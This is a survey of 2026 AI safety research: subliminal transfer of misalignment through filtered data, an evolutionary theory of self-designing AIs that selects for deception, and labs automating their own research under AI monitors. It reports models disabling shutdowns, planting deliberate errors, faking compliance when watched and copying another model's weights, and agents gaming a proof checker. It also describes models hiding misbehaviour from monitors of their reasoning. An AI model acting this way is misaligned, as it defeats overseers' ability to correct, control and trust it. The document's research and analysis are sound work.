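A love of owls is harmless, so the team also tried a teacher that behaved badly. They trained GPT-4.1 on computer code with security flaws, which earlier work had found to cause bad behavior on many unrelated subjects. This teacher also wrote lists of numbers, and the filter now rejected 34 more numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. An AI judge rated almost 10 percent of the student's replies to harmless prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", as misaligned, compared with below 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

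The experiment closest to real practice used written solutions to school mathematics problems. The team discarded every solution that had a wrong answer or that an AI judge flagged as suspicious, which removed 56 percent of the misaligned teacher's solutions. About 8 percent of the student's replies to the harmless prompts were still misaligned. Some recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity, although the training data contained nothing like that. A judge could therefore be right about every solution it approved and still help pass on the teacher's misaligned behavior.

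Hidden references to owls are an unlikely explanation. The number lists used only 16 characters, none of them letters. When the team put the same lists into a model's instructions instead of training on them, its preferences didn't change. A model used to identify the hidden trait from the lists did no better than chance.

The effect also did not usually pass between models that started from different weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could teach each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that they share a starting point. GPT-4.1 mini and nano had different starting points, and the team found no reliable transfer between them and the others. This limits what a company's model can pick up from training on a rival's outputs, but it offers little protection when a company trains several versions from the same base model.

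### Why a shared starting point matters

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0, and the model answers question 1 with *a* + *b* and question 2 with *a*. Training one copy, the teacher, on question 1 raises both its weights to 0.1, so it answers 0.2 to question 1 and 0.1 to question 2. A second copy, the student, also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to copy the teacher's answer to question 2. This raises its *a* to 0.1 and leaves *b* at 0. The student's answer to question 1 is then 0.1, halfway to the teacher's, although it was never trained on question 1.

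Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let *d* be the direction in which training moves the teacher's weights, and *ε* the small size of that step. On an input *x*, the teacher's output changes by about *εJ*(*x*)*d*, where *J*(*x*) describes how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student with the same starting weights now takes one small training step to copy the new outputs. If training measures error by the squared difference, the student's weights move in proportion to the average of

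*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*d*.

The overlap of this movement with *d* is the average of |*J*(*x*)*d*|², which is never negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If the overlap is above zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at what the teacher was learning, even if the two trained on unrelated inputs. The proof also holds for the error measure developers normally use for language models.

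If the teacher and student start from different weights, a student that copies the teacher mostly learns the differences that already existed between them. The teacher's recent training changed it only slightly by comparison, so the student learns little of that change.

The theorem covers one very small training step, whereas the experiments used many steps on filtered samples of the teacher's output, so it explains why the effect is possible but does not predict how strong it will be in a real model. In a small image-recognition network, the team partly restored the effect between models with different starting points by first training the student to imitate the teacher's original state. Companies often train one model to imitate another, so a different starting point may not always prevent transfer.

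### How far subliminal learning extends

Later work has found the effect in more realistic data and with more complicated traits. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) used paraphrases of ordinary sentences, checked for accuracy. Student models trained on them became about 19 percentage points more likely to choose dolphins when the sentences were unrelated to that preference, and 18 points more likely when the sentences contradicted it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can pick up better letter counting, a hidden trigger for a particular behavior, and a tendency to hack its environment, though the results depended on the exact setup.

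Other tests suggest the effect is fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main finding and found a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, but essentially none in Ministral. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a limited set of corrections to them. In the open-weight models they studied, the effect was strongest when LoRA allowed a moderate amount of correction, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

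The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. Before training, Qwen named the wolf as its favorite animal 8.9 percent of the time. After training, it did so up to 50.4 percent of the time when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but only about 13 percent of the time when the test left them out.

If these results also hold for the largest models, companies that retrain all of a model's weights face much less risk. The theorem is consistent with this, because over many steps a model may learn to reproduce the teacher's numbers in another way. But Nief and colleagues could not examine the training service that produced the strongest original results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works.

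Filtering may also improve. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new tasks, though the effect was uneven. In one task, a liking for whales appeared in nearly every answer the student gave, while a liking for giraffes didn't transfer at all. The paper also describes a method that detected and prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance on the task. Until such methods have been shown to work on large models, companies would be wise to test the teacher as well as its data, and to record which model produced which data.

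### Models that protect other models

Subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher to have any aim, but *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that models will sometimes act to keep another model running when nobody has asked them to. The researchers told a model about its past interactions with another AI system, then gave it a task on which that system's survival depended. All eight models in the study, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other system. They put deliberate errors in their answers, changed settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere.

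They did this more often for systems that had been cooperative, but also for uncooperative ones. The highest rate was 99 percent, but that doesn't show how often models would do the same in ordinary use. The models may also have been imitating how people in their training data treat colleagues. Whatever the reason, a model with this tendency would be a poor choice to decide which other models a company retires. It might pass a failing system, and the company would then keep a version it had meant to remove.

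### A shortcut spreads among 100 agents

Google DeepMind simulated a scientific conference to see how a large group of AI agents would work together. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and report problems. The checking software added each proof it accepted to a library that every agent could read. The agents had instructions not to cheat.

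According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a weakness in the checking software. The agent could redefine the symbols in a problem to make the statement trivial, then prove that statement and get credit for the original. Over the next 27 minutes, solutions to the remaining problems began to appear.

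The software scored these empty proofs as successes, just as the Darwin Gödel Machine's checker gave variant 114 a perfect score for removing its markers. But here the mistake also spread, because accepted proofs went into the library. For a while, other agents could find the trick there, and they wrote it down in their own notes and used it on other problems.

Most agents did not use the trick. Nine percent used it deliberately, and another 5 percent held back at first but joined in after seeing others get ahead. Sixty-two percent never noticed it. The remaining 24 percent refused to use it, and some of them checked suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed repairs. These shares describe one group of agents and may not hold for other tasks or models, but they show that copies of the same model can behave quite differently depending on what they see. The agents that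 objected could help a company catch such a problem early, provided someone with authority over the checker reads their complaints.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test also focused on how it scored them, according to an outside investigation cited in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026).

### Correcting a biased judge

Companies may still have good reason to use AI judges despite these findings. Human judges are biased too, and they get tired and reward flattery. Models are also easier to test than people. Engineers can show a model the same pair of answers a thousand times, swapping their order or changing one word, whereas a person would remember the earlier trials. They can remove much of the position bias by having the model judge each pair in both orders and ignoring choices that change with the order.

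Other corrections target particular biases. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that having a judge reason at length before deciding reduces its harmful self-preference. Using a panel of judges from several developers should reduce the effect of each judge's bias toward its own model family, but not of a preference they all share. Companies can look for a shared preference by comparing the judges' choices with those of careful people. A gap as large as the one Laurito and colleagues found for products would show up within a few dozen comparisons.

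When a task has a right answer, a company can check the result directly and rely less on judges. This is only as reliable as the checker. In the simulated conference, the software searched for forbidden words, compared code and confirmed that the proof ran, but it didn't fully test whether the proof established the intended statement. A stricter check could have fixed this. For answers that no program can check, such as advice to a worried patient, companies still have to compare the judges' choices with people's.

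People's mistakes also tend to differ, while one AI judge can make the same mistake in millions of comparisons. That makes its errors more consequential, but also easier to correct once someone has found them. A company has to find and correct errors again whenever it replaces the judge with a newer model.

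## April 2026: a mathematical theory of AI systems that design their successors

An AI judge with a slight bias can change a whole population of models over many rounds, but the earlier calculation assumed that winners simply leave copies. If AI systems design the next candidates themselves, the outcome also depends on what they propose. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, modeled this in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In his model, programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each program gets. He asked where this process leads in the long run and whether people would benefit.

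### When average fitness has to rise

Harris starts with the Price equation and applies it to fitness itself, writing *f* for the number of offspring an individual leaves and *f̄* for the population's average. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, Var(*f*), so

change in *f̄* = Var(*f*) / *f̄* + E(*f*Δ*f*) / *f̄*.

Here Δ*f* is the average difference in fitness between a parent's offspring and the parent, and E is an average over all parents. Without mutation, offspring have the same fitness as their parents, so the last term is zero. Variance is never negative, so average fitness then rises until every remaining individual is equally fit. In 1930, the biologist Ronald Fisher called a version of this result the fundamental theorem of natural selection.

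Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves two. Average fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises by 0.25 / 1.5, to about 1.67. Now suppose a quarter of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the weaker type. The last term becomes −0.17, which cancels the gain. If more of them mutate, average fitness falls, even though selection favors the fitter type as strongly as before.

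The theorem also requires each type's fitness to stay fixed. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) lets fitness depend on the whole population, and average fitness can then fall even without mutation. For example, some AI agents in a shared workspace might disrupt the others' work. Suppose disrupters always leave 0.1 more copies than the rest, but everyone's fitness drops by 0.5 as the disrupters' share of the population rises from 0 to 100%. Disrupters take over, and average fitness falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Baez proves a weaker result that still holds in such cases, which is that the more fitness varies, the faster the mix of types changes, whether or not average fitness rises.

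Mutation can let a less fit type outgrow the fittest one. Suppose organisms vary in two traits, and one type has a fitness of 4 that drops away within about the size of a typical mutation. Another type has a fitness of 2 that declines over ten times that distance. By Harris's formula for this case, the first population's long-run growth factor is about 1.5 and the second's is about 1.8, because the first keeps losing offspring to harmful mutations. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

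### A tree of programs

DNA mutations are mostly small and random, and a later one can undo an earlier one. An AI system that designs its successor might change nearly everything at once, and its lineage is very unlikely to return to an old design. The number of possible one-terabyte programs has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore represents programs as an infinite tree that starts from one program and branches at every generation, with no branch leading back to an earlier program.

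Two quantities determine what happens on the tree. The first, *Q*ₙₘ, is the probability that program *m* proposes program *n* when it proposes a successor. This depends only on the programs, since people can run a program but can't decide what it will propose. The second, *f*ₘ, is the computing power that people give to *m*'s descendants, which is its fitness. If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

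*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*),

where Σₘ means adding up over all parents.

Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2. It proposes program X three times out of four and program Y otherwise, so one unit of the first program becomes 1.5 units of X and 0.5 units of Y. If X has a fitness of 1 and Y a fitness of 4, X leaves 1.5 units of successors and Y leaves 2. Y's descendants are already more common than X's, even though the first program proposed Y less often.

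In this model, AI systems make only the first of the four decisions, which is to propose a change. People make the other three, and *f* summarizes the result.

### Measuring success by descendants

Harris measures a program's long-run success by its lineage exponent. If *Z*(*s*) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of the program has after *s* generations, the lineage exponent is the value that *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows. This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation, with compounding taken into account.

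Suppose lineage A multiplies by 1.5 in each of its first five generations and then stays the same size, while lineage B multiplies by 1.1 in every generation.

| Generation | Size of A | Size of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.59 | 1.61 | 17% |
| 21 | 7.59 | 7.40 | 49% |
| 22 | 7.59 | 8.14 | 52% |
| 50 | 7.59 | 117.39 | 94% |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.1. B overtakes A at generation 22, and its share then approaches 100 percent. Comparing their sizes before generation 22 would have favored A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates coding agents by their descendants' test results, which is a short-range estimate of the same kind of success.

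Harris's takeover criterion extends this comparison to any trait by splitting all programs into those that have the trait and those that don't. If one group's long-run growth factor is higher than the other's, its share of the population approaches 100 percent. If growth fluctuates forever without settling on a single factor, one group's lowest long-run factor has to exceed the other's highest for it to take over. If only its highest factor is higher, it repeatedly comes close to taking over, but the other group may recover in between.

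A descendant's lineage exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total already includes the descendant's whole lineage. In one of Harris's examples, a program with fitness 1 has two possible successors, with fitness 1.5 and 0.5. Each of those has two more, and the steps get smaller every time. After two steps, the fitness values are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, and the lineage exponents are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, respectively. The program at 1.25 is fitter than the original, but its lineage dies out because its descendants can never exceed 1.5. If safe AI designs had a lower maximum fitness, their lineage could disappear for the same reason, long before it reached that maximum.

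### Why fitness can fall, and what locking adds

If every program proposed just one successor, slightly less fit than itself, fitness could fall toward zero. People would still control the computing power but would have no better program to give it to. Harris also notes that a temporary drop in fitness might be necessary to reach a better design.

One partial remedy is to give every program a minimum chance, *η*, of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself, which a program could do by sometimes proposing itself. This sets a low floor on long-run growth. If *η* is 0.1 and the highest fitness the programs can reach is 2, the floor is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Average fitness may also rise and fall forever, because a copy of a good program can keep proposing bad successors.

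Harris's stronger condition, locking, requires every program to have a chance of at least *η* of proposing an exact copy that will only ever copy itself and will always keep the same fitness. He proves that if fitness also has a finite upper bound, average fitness approaches the highest value the programs can reach, and nearly the whole population ends up close to that value.

The proof divides the population in two, using a fitness level just below the maximum. If the highest reachable fitness is 2 and *η* is 0.1, that level could be 1.9. The top group is then the locked programs with fitness above 1.9, and the remainder is everything else.

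- The top group contains at least one line of locked copies. That line multiplies by more than 1.9 in every generation, so the group's long-run growth factor is above 1.9.
- The remainder can't grow faster than 1.9. Members with fitness of 1.9 or less obviously can't. Members with higher fitness are unlocked, so at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies that join the top group. What they leave in the remainder therefore grows by at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8.
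- Nothing returns from the top group to the remainder, because locked programs only copy themselves.

By the takeover criterion, the top group's share approaches 100 percent. The same argument works for any other level below 2, so average fitness approaches 2.

The maximum is the best that these programs would propose, so a much better program might exist that none of them would design. The theorem also sets no time limit. Suppose a locked program with a fitness of 2 starts as one millionth of a population in which everything else multiplies by 1.9 each generation. The locked program would need about 270 generations to make up half of the population.

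Under these conditions, nearly all running programs end up as locked copies, and only a shrinking minority designs anything new. That could help people, because thoroughly checking one locked program would also check all its copies. A company could approximate locking by storing every version and reserving some computing power to run old ones unchanged.

But the proof also requires locked programs to keep the same fitness forever, which few AI models do. A company may give a model less computing power simply because a better one has come out. If locked programs lose fitness as their rivals improve, they no longer preserve past gains and the proof fails. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), Fisher expected something similar in nature, where he thought a worsening environment would roughly cancel the gains from selection.

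### What people get out of it

Fitness measures only how much computing power a program's descendants receive, so Harris uses a separate quantity, utility, for benefit to people. He assumes that total utility is the sum of the utility each running program contributes. Programs with the same fitness may differ in utility, and people may be unable to tell which programs benefit them more. He writes *μ*(*f*) for the average utility of programs with fitness *f*.

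If *μ* has no sudden jumps and stays within finite limits, and the conditions for convergence hold, expected utility approaches *μ*(*f*\*), where *f*\* is the highest reachable fitness. This benefits people only if the fittest programs are also good for them. Suppose average utility is 5 at a fitness of 1, 8 at 1.5 and 3 at 2, perhaps because programs attract the most computing power by being addictive. If the highest reachable fitness is 2, the population evolves past the fitness that is best for people, and expected utility settles at 3.

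A single catastrophic program can also make the result fail. In Harris's example, utility is the logarithm of fitness, so a program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity. Even if such programs become extremely rare, any chance of one makes expected utility minus infinity. Real disasters aren't infinitely bad, but a harmful type of program can grow in number even as its share of the population shrinks. If its share halves in every generation while the total population triples, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. People who fear a single disaster therefore need to limit the number of dangerous programs as well as their share.

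Without an upper limit on fitness, locking no longer ensures that unfit programs become rare. In another of Harris's examples, each new design is so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring vastly outnumber all earlier programs. If a tenth of those offspring are locked copies, a tenth are the next design and the rest have zero fitness, then nearly 80 percent of the population has zero fitness in generation after generation. Average fitness still grows without limit because the few successes are so fit, so a company that tracked only the average would see rapid progress.

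Harris therefore suggests that bounded fitness may help. A score out of 100 is bounded, whereas the money a system earns may have no obvious limit. But once many programs reach the top score, selection no longer distinguishes between them, even if some are good for people and others aren't.

### Capability and deception

Harris also considers programs that gain computing power partly by fooling the people who evaluate them. He divides fitness into two parts,

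*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D,

where *f*_C comes from real capability and *f*_D from deception. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so that a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and bounded fitness, total fitness approaches its maximum. A sum of independent parts reaches its maximum only when both parts do, so selection favors programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

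Suppose capability can add up to 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.5. A fully capable honest program has a fitness of 1.5, and an equally capable, fully deceptive one has a fitness of 2. If they start with equal shares, the deceptive program has a 95 percent share after ten generations. If deception adds only 0.01, the same shift takes about 430 generations. In this model, a smaller reward for deception only delays this outcome.

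In this theory, a program can be deceptive without intending to deceive, and Harris treats the programs as mechanisms. Charles Ofria's digital organisms would count as deceptive because they copied themselves slowly in his test and quickly elsewhere.

The result depends on deception raising fitness. If evaluators catch it often enough and respond by withdrawing computing power, it lowers fitness, and the same theorem predicts that it will die out. Suppose deception adds 0.5 to a program's fitness when it works and subtracts 1.0 when evaluators catch it. On average, it raises fitness only if they catch it less than a third of the time. But detection rates can differ between programs. Evaluators might catch 60 percent of crude deceptions and 10 percent of skillful ones, which would remove the crude deceivers and leave the skillful ones to spread.

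The assumption that capability and deception are independent may also be wrong. If deceiving people uses computing power that a program needs for its work, selection may lead to less deception. But if the skills that make a program capable also help it deceive, as Müller and colleagues' argument about cognitive ability suggests, capability and deception may increase together faster than in Harris's model.

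### Should tests replace human judges?

Harris provisionally advises people to allocate computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgment, because a program can't improve its score on such a task by winning people over. He acknowledges that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but says this wouldn't specifically favor deceiving people.

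Automatic tests have failed too, for example by giving a perfect score to variant 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite an experiment in which models trained to exploit coding tests then behaved badly in unrelated safety tests. A lineage selected by flawed tests could therefore become dangerous to people even if human opinion had never affected its fitness.

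A test can also be accurate and still leave out something people care about. Brennan and colleagues model agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In a test environment that rewards only completion, the lineage whose members always complete the task grows fastest. The agents then move to an environment that rewards task completion in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce, so a lineage that always completes the task has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of lasting ten generations. In reality, people might not learn that conduct mattered until the test had failed to prevent an accident.

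Adding a fixed-weight score for good conduct doesn't fully solve the problem, because the task's value eventually outweighs the rule as it grows, even in situations where people never reward breaking the rule. Brennan and colleagues find that agents do better when they learn from experience with people rewarding each action, but later training that rewards only task completion can undo what they learned.

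Harris's advice therefore suits work with checkable answers, such as making a chip's arithmetic circuit smaller. For other work, someone has to decide what the test should reward. Letting people veto systems that pass the tests would be sensible, but it would also bring back the problem Harris wants to avoid, because a veto affects fitness and so would favor systems that people fail to catch.

People could instead spend more effort judging the tests. A program would gain less by fooling someone who was examining a test than by fooling someone who was deciding what happens to the program. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that rewards completed coding tasks but overlooks permission violations, and so may accept an unsafe repair. It recommends scoring the same candidates with different versions of an evaluator, which can reveal whether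 the selection criterion has changed.

### How fast directed evolution could go

Harris proves where evolution leads under his assumptions, but not how quickly it gets there. Lo and Zhao calculate speeds in their simpler model, in which a lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its members taking an action matches the probability that the action succeeds. They suppose that this probability suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6 at a time when one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage suited to the new probability. The table gives the average number of generations before the population has eliminated 99 percent of the resulting loss in growth.

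| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection only | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, plus one self-generated variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus ten self-generated variants per generation | 3.9 |

Learning closes 10 percent of the remaining gap in each generation, and each variant closes a random fraction of up to half. Selection alone is slow mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out so rare that, by Lo and Zhao's formula, it takes about 114 generations to become common. Learning and search avoid this wait by improving the majority directly. Extra variants help less and less, because even the best can close at most half of the remaining gap.

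These figures assume that every variant is an improvement by the evaluator's standard. Harris allows programs to propose much worse successors. This is more realistic, because many of the agents the Darwin Gödel Machine generated could no longer edit code.

The same formulas show how long a mistaken evaluator's effects could last. Suppose the correct value is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards programs for approaching 0.55. With one variant per generation, a lineage typically closes about 98 percent of the gap to the wrong target within ten generations. A correct lineage that starts with a share of one in 10,000 then needs roughly 1,800 generations to become equally common. If the evaluator's target is 0.5, it needs about 460, because the larger error slows the mistaken lineage's growth more. Smaller errors can therefore persist longer. If nobody has kept a correct lineage, selection can't fix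 the error.

### Programs that communicate and respond

Harris assumes that people decide how much computing power every program gets. That is roughly true of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but once a company publishes a model's weights, many people make that decision. The theory also leaves out programs that take computing power for themselves. A program that could pay for its own servers would partly determine its own fitness, and people would have to find and stop its copies to regain control.

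The programs in the model also don't communicate, but OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, during the cybersecurity test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Brennan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents started in separate environments but found a software registry that all of them could reach. They used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some helped others without benefiting themselves. If programs can help or sabotage each other, a program's fitness depends on which others are running, and average fitness may fall as it did with the disrupters. A tree also can't represent two programs merging their code, so it would be unclear whose lineage the result belonged to.

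Harris's last major simplification is to assume that a program's proposals don't depend on what people are doing. A real AI system might read its evaluators' reports and use them to design its successor. *Q* would then change whenever people changed *f*, and a new penalty could lead to designs that avoid the penalty without fixing the problem. Brennan and colleagues cite a training experiment that has already produced something similar. It penalized models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning, and under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of abandoning it.

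*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a later paper by Lo and Zhao, cites Harris's model as related work and relaxes one of these assumptions by letting people's responses change along with the AI systems.

### If AI systems set fitness

Harris's theorems don't depend on who determines fitness. If an AI judge does so using a criterion that never changes, fitness still approaches its maximum under the same conditions, but fitness is now whatever the judge rewards. Anything that raises the judge's scores without making a system more useful has the same effect as deception in Harris's model. The preference for model-written text that Laurito and colleagues found could be one example, and it would persist even if people no longer took part in the process.

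It becomes harder to predict the outcome if the judges belong to the population they are judging. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* mentions two existing methods, Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, that use model-generated judgments in the improvement process. Suppose a population contains bold and careful systems, and judges come from it at random. Bold judges give bold candidates a fitness of 1.2 and careful ones 1.0. Careful judges give careful candidates 1.1 and bold ones 1.0. If *p* is the share of bold systems, then

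fitness of bold systems = 1 + 0.2*p*,

fitness of careful systems = 1 + 0.1(1 − *p*).

Bold systems are fitter whenever *p* is above one third, so they take over if they start at 40 percent of the population and die out if they start at 30 percent. Average fitness rises in both cases, so a company watching the scores would see steady improvement. The result doesn't depend on which type is better for people.

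In Harris's model, *f* is also people's only means of control, because they can't choose what the programs propose. If AI systems set *f*, people can still step in as long as they control the hardware, but they can't tell from the scores when they need to. In the example, they could find out by keeping a first-generation judge, or a panel of people, outside the population to rescore later systems.

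## June to December 2026: how far AI companies have handed over AI research

In Harris's model, AI systems propose their successors, while people evaluate them, choose between them and allocate computing power. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of how they divide the work in practice. Their AI systems do much of the coding and experimenting, and a growing part of the evaluation. People still choose which research to pursue and which models to release, and control the computing power. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which sell the systems they describe, but outside researchers have begun to check it.

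### Writing code and proposing experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits of percent before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

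Claude is particularly good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

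How well a model decides what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Across 129 such moments, Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April.

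But Anthropic had picked moments when researchers made poor decisions. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If this rate and the earlier one held generally, a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if over two-thirds of researchers' decisions were poor. Claude could apparently help a researcher who is stuck, but the test gives little reason to let it direct the research.

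OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company has achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

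### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, tries to measure the whole research process. It rates work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

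Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which Claude collaborates under close direction. Excluding the work Claude led, that leaves roughly two-thirds at AL3. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

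A person still sets the task and can reject the result in the 26 percent of work that agents lead, so that figure isn't the share of decisions they make. But work could count as "supervised" whether an engineer reads every line an agent wrote or only the agent's summary. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and giving each its own supervisor would take tens of thousands of people.

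Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, and that developers have no standard method for such measurements. The figure would be too high if the models overrated other models' contributions or had no record of the advice people gave each other in person. The rise since February is more reliable than the exact level, as long as the same models made the ratings every month.

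In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a thezvi commentary on these and later measurements, Benjamin Todd extrapolates the trend. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter. Companies have good reason to hand over the easiest work first, so progress could slow even if the models keep improving.

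### Evaluating the work

Anthropic has also delegated part of the evaluation to Claude. An automated reviewer now checks every change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change goes in. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that caused earlier incidents on its website.

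A Claude model also judges whether the company's coding sessions succeeded. By its count, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. OpenAI also uses an AI system to classify whether its agents succeeded. Researchers have found biases of a few percentage points when models judge related models. Biases that small could not explain a 50-point rise, but they could decide a close choice between two candidates.

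The work has grown faster than people's capacity to review it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and expects that once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, they will stop writing code and only review it. Suppose a colleague used to need an hour to review the code an engineer produced in a day. If the engineer now produces eight times as much, reviewing it with the same care takes the colleague's whole working day. The company can accept the delay, check less carefully or give more of the reviewing to AI.

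The agents' actions are even harder to review, because many of them never become code. A monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before they carry it out. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks records of the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious are sent to people.

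People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two records per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore see roughly one in every one to two million records. Reviewing so few may be a good use of their time if the monitors rank the cases well. But if the monitors classify a harmful habit as normal, people may never see it.

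Reading a fairly large random sample of records could reveal such habits. If a habit appeared in one record in 10,000, people reading 50 random records a week would have about a 23 percent chance of seeing it within a year. At 1,000 a week, the chance would be more than 99 percent. They would also have to recognize the habit, which is difficult when each record looks harmless by itself.

### Choosing research and allocating computing power

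OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. The company sorted its agents' output into categories based on six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the output.

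This is weak evidence that people make the important choices, because choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than programming it. An agent could recommend one of two research directions in a single sentence, and a busy manager might accept nearly all such recommendations. A better measure would be how often people reject the agents' recommendations, and whether they could explain their choices without the agents' analysis.

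At Anthropic, employees working with Claude now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in judgment in choosing goals, and that people are better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. These choices affect future models more than most individual lines of code do.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows that people there can still reallocate computing power quickly. On July 20, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that relies on scores, on its latest models meant for release. On August 7, it restricted its Astra model further because preliminary evidence suggested Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

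The following week, the computing power used for this kind of training fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 percent for other models. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

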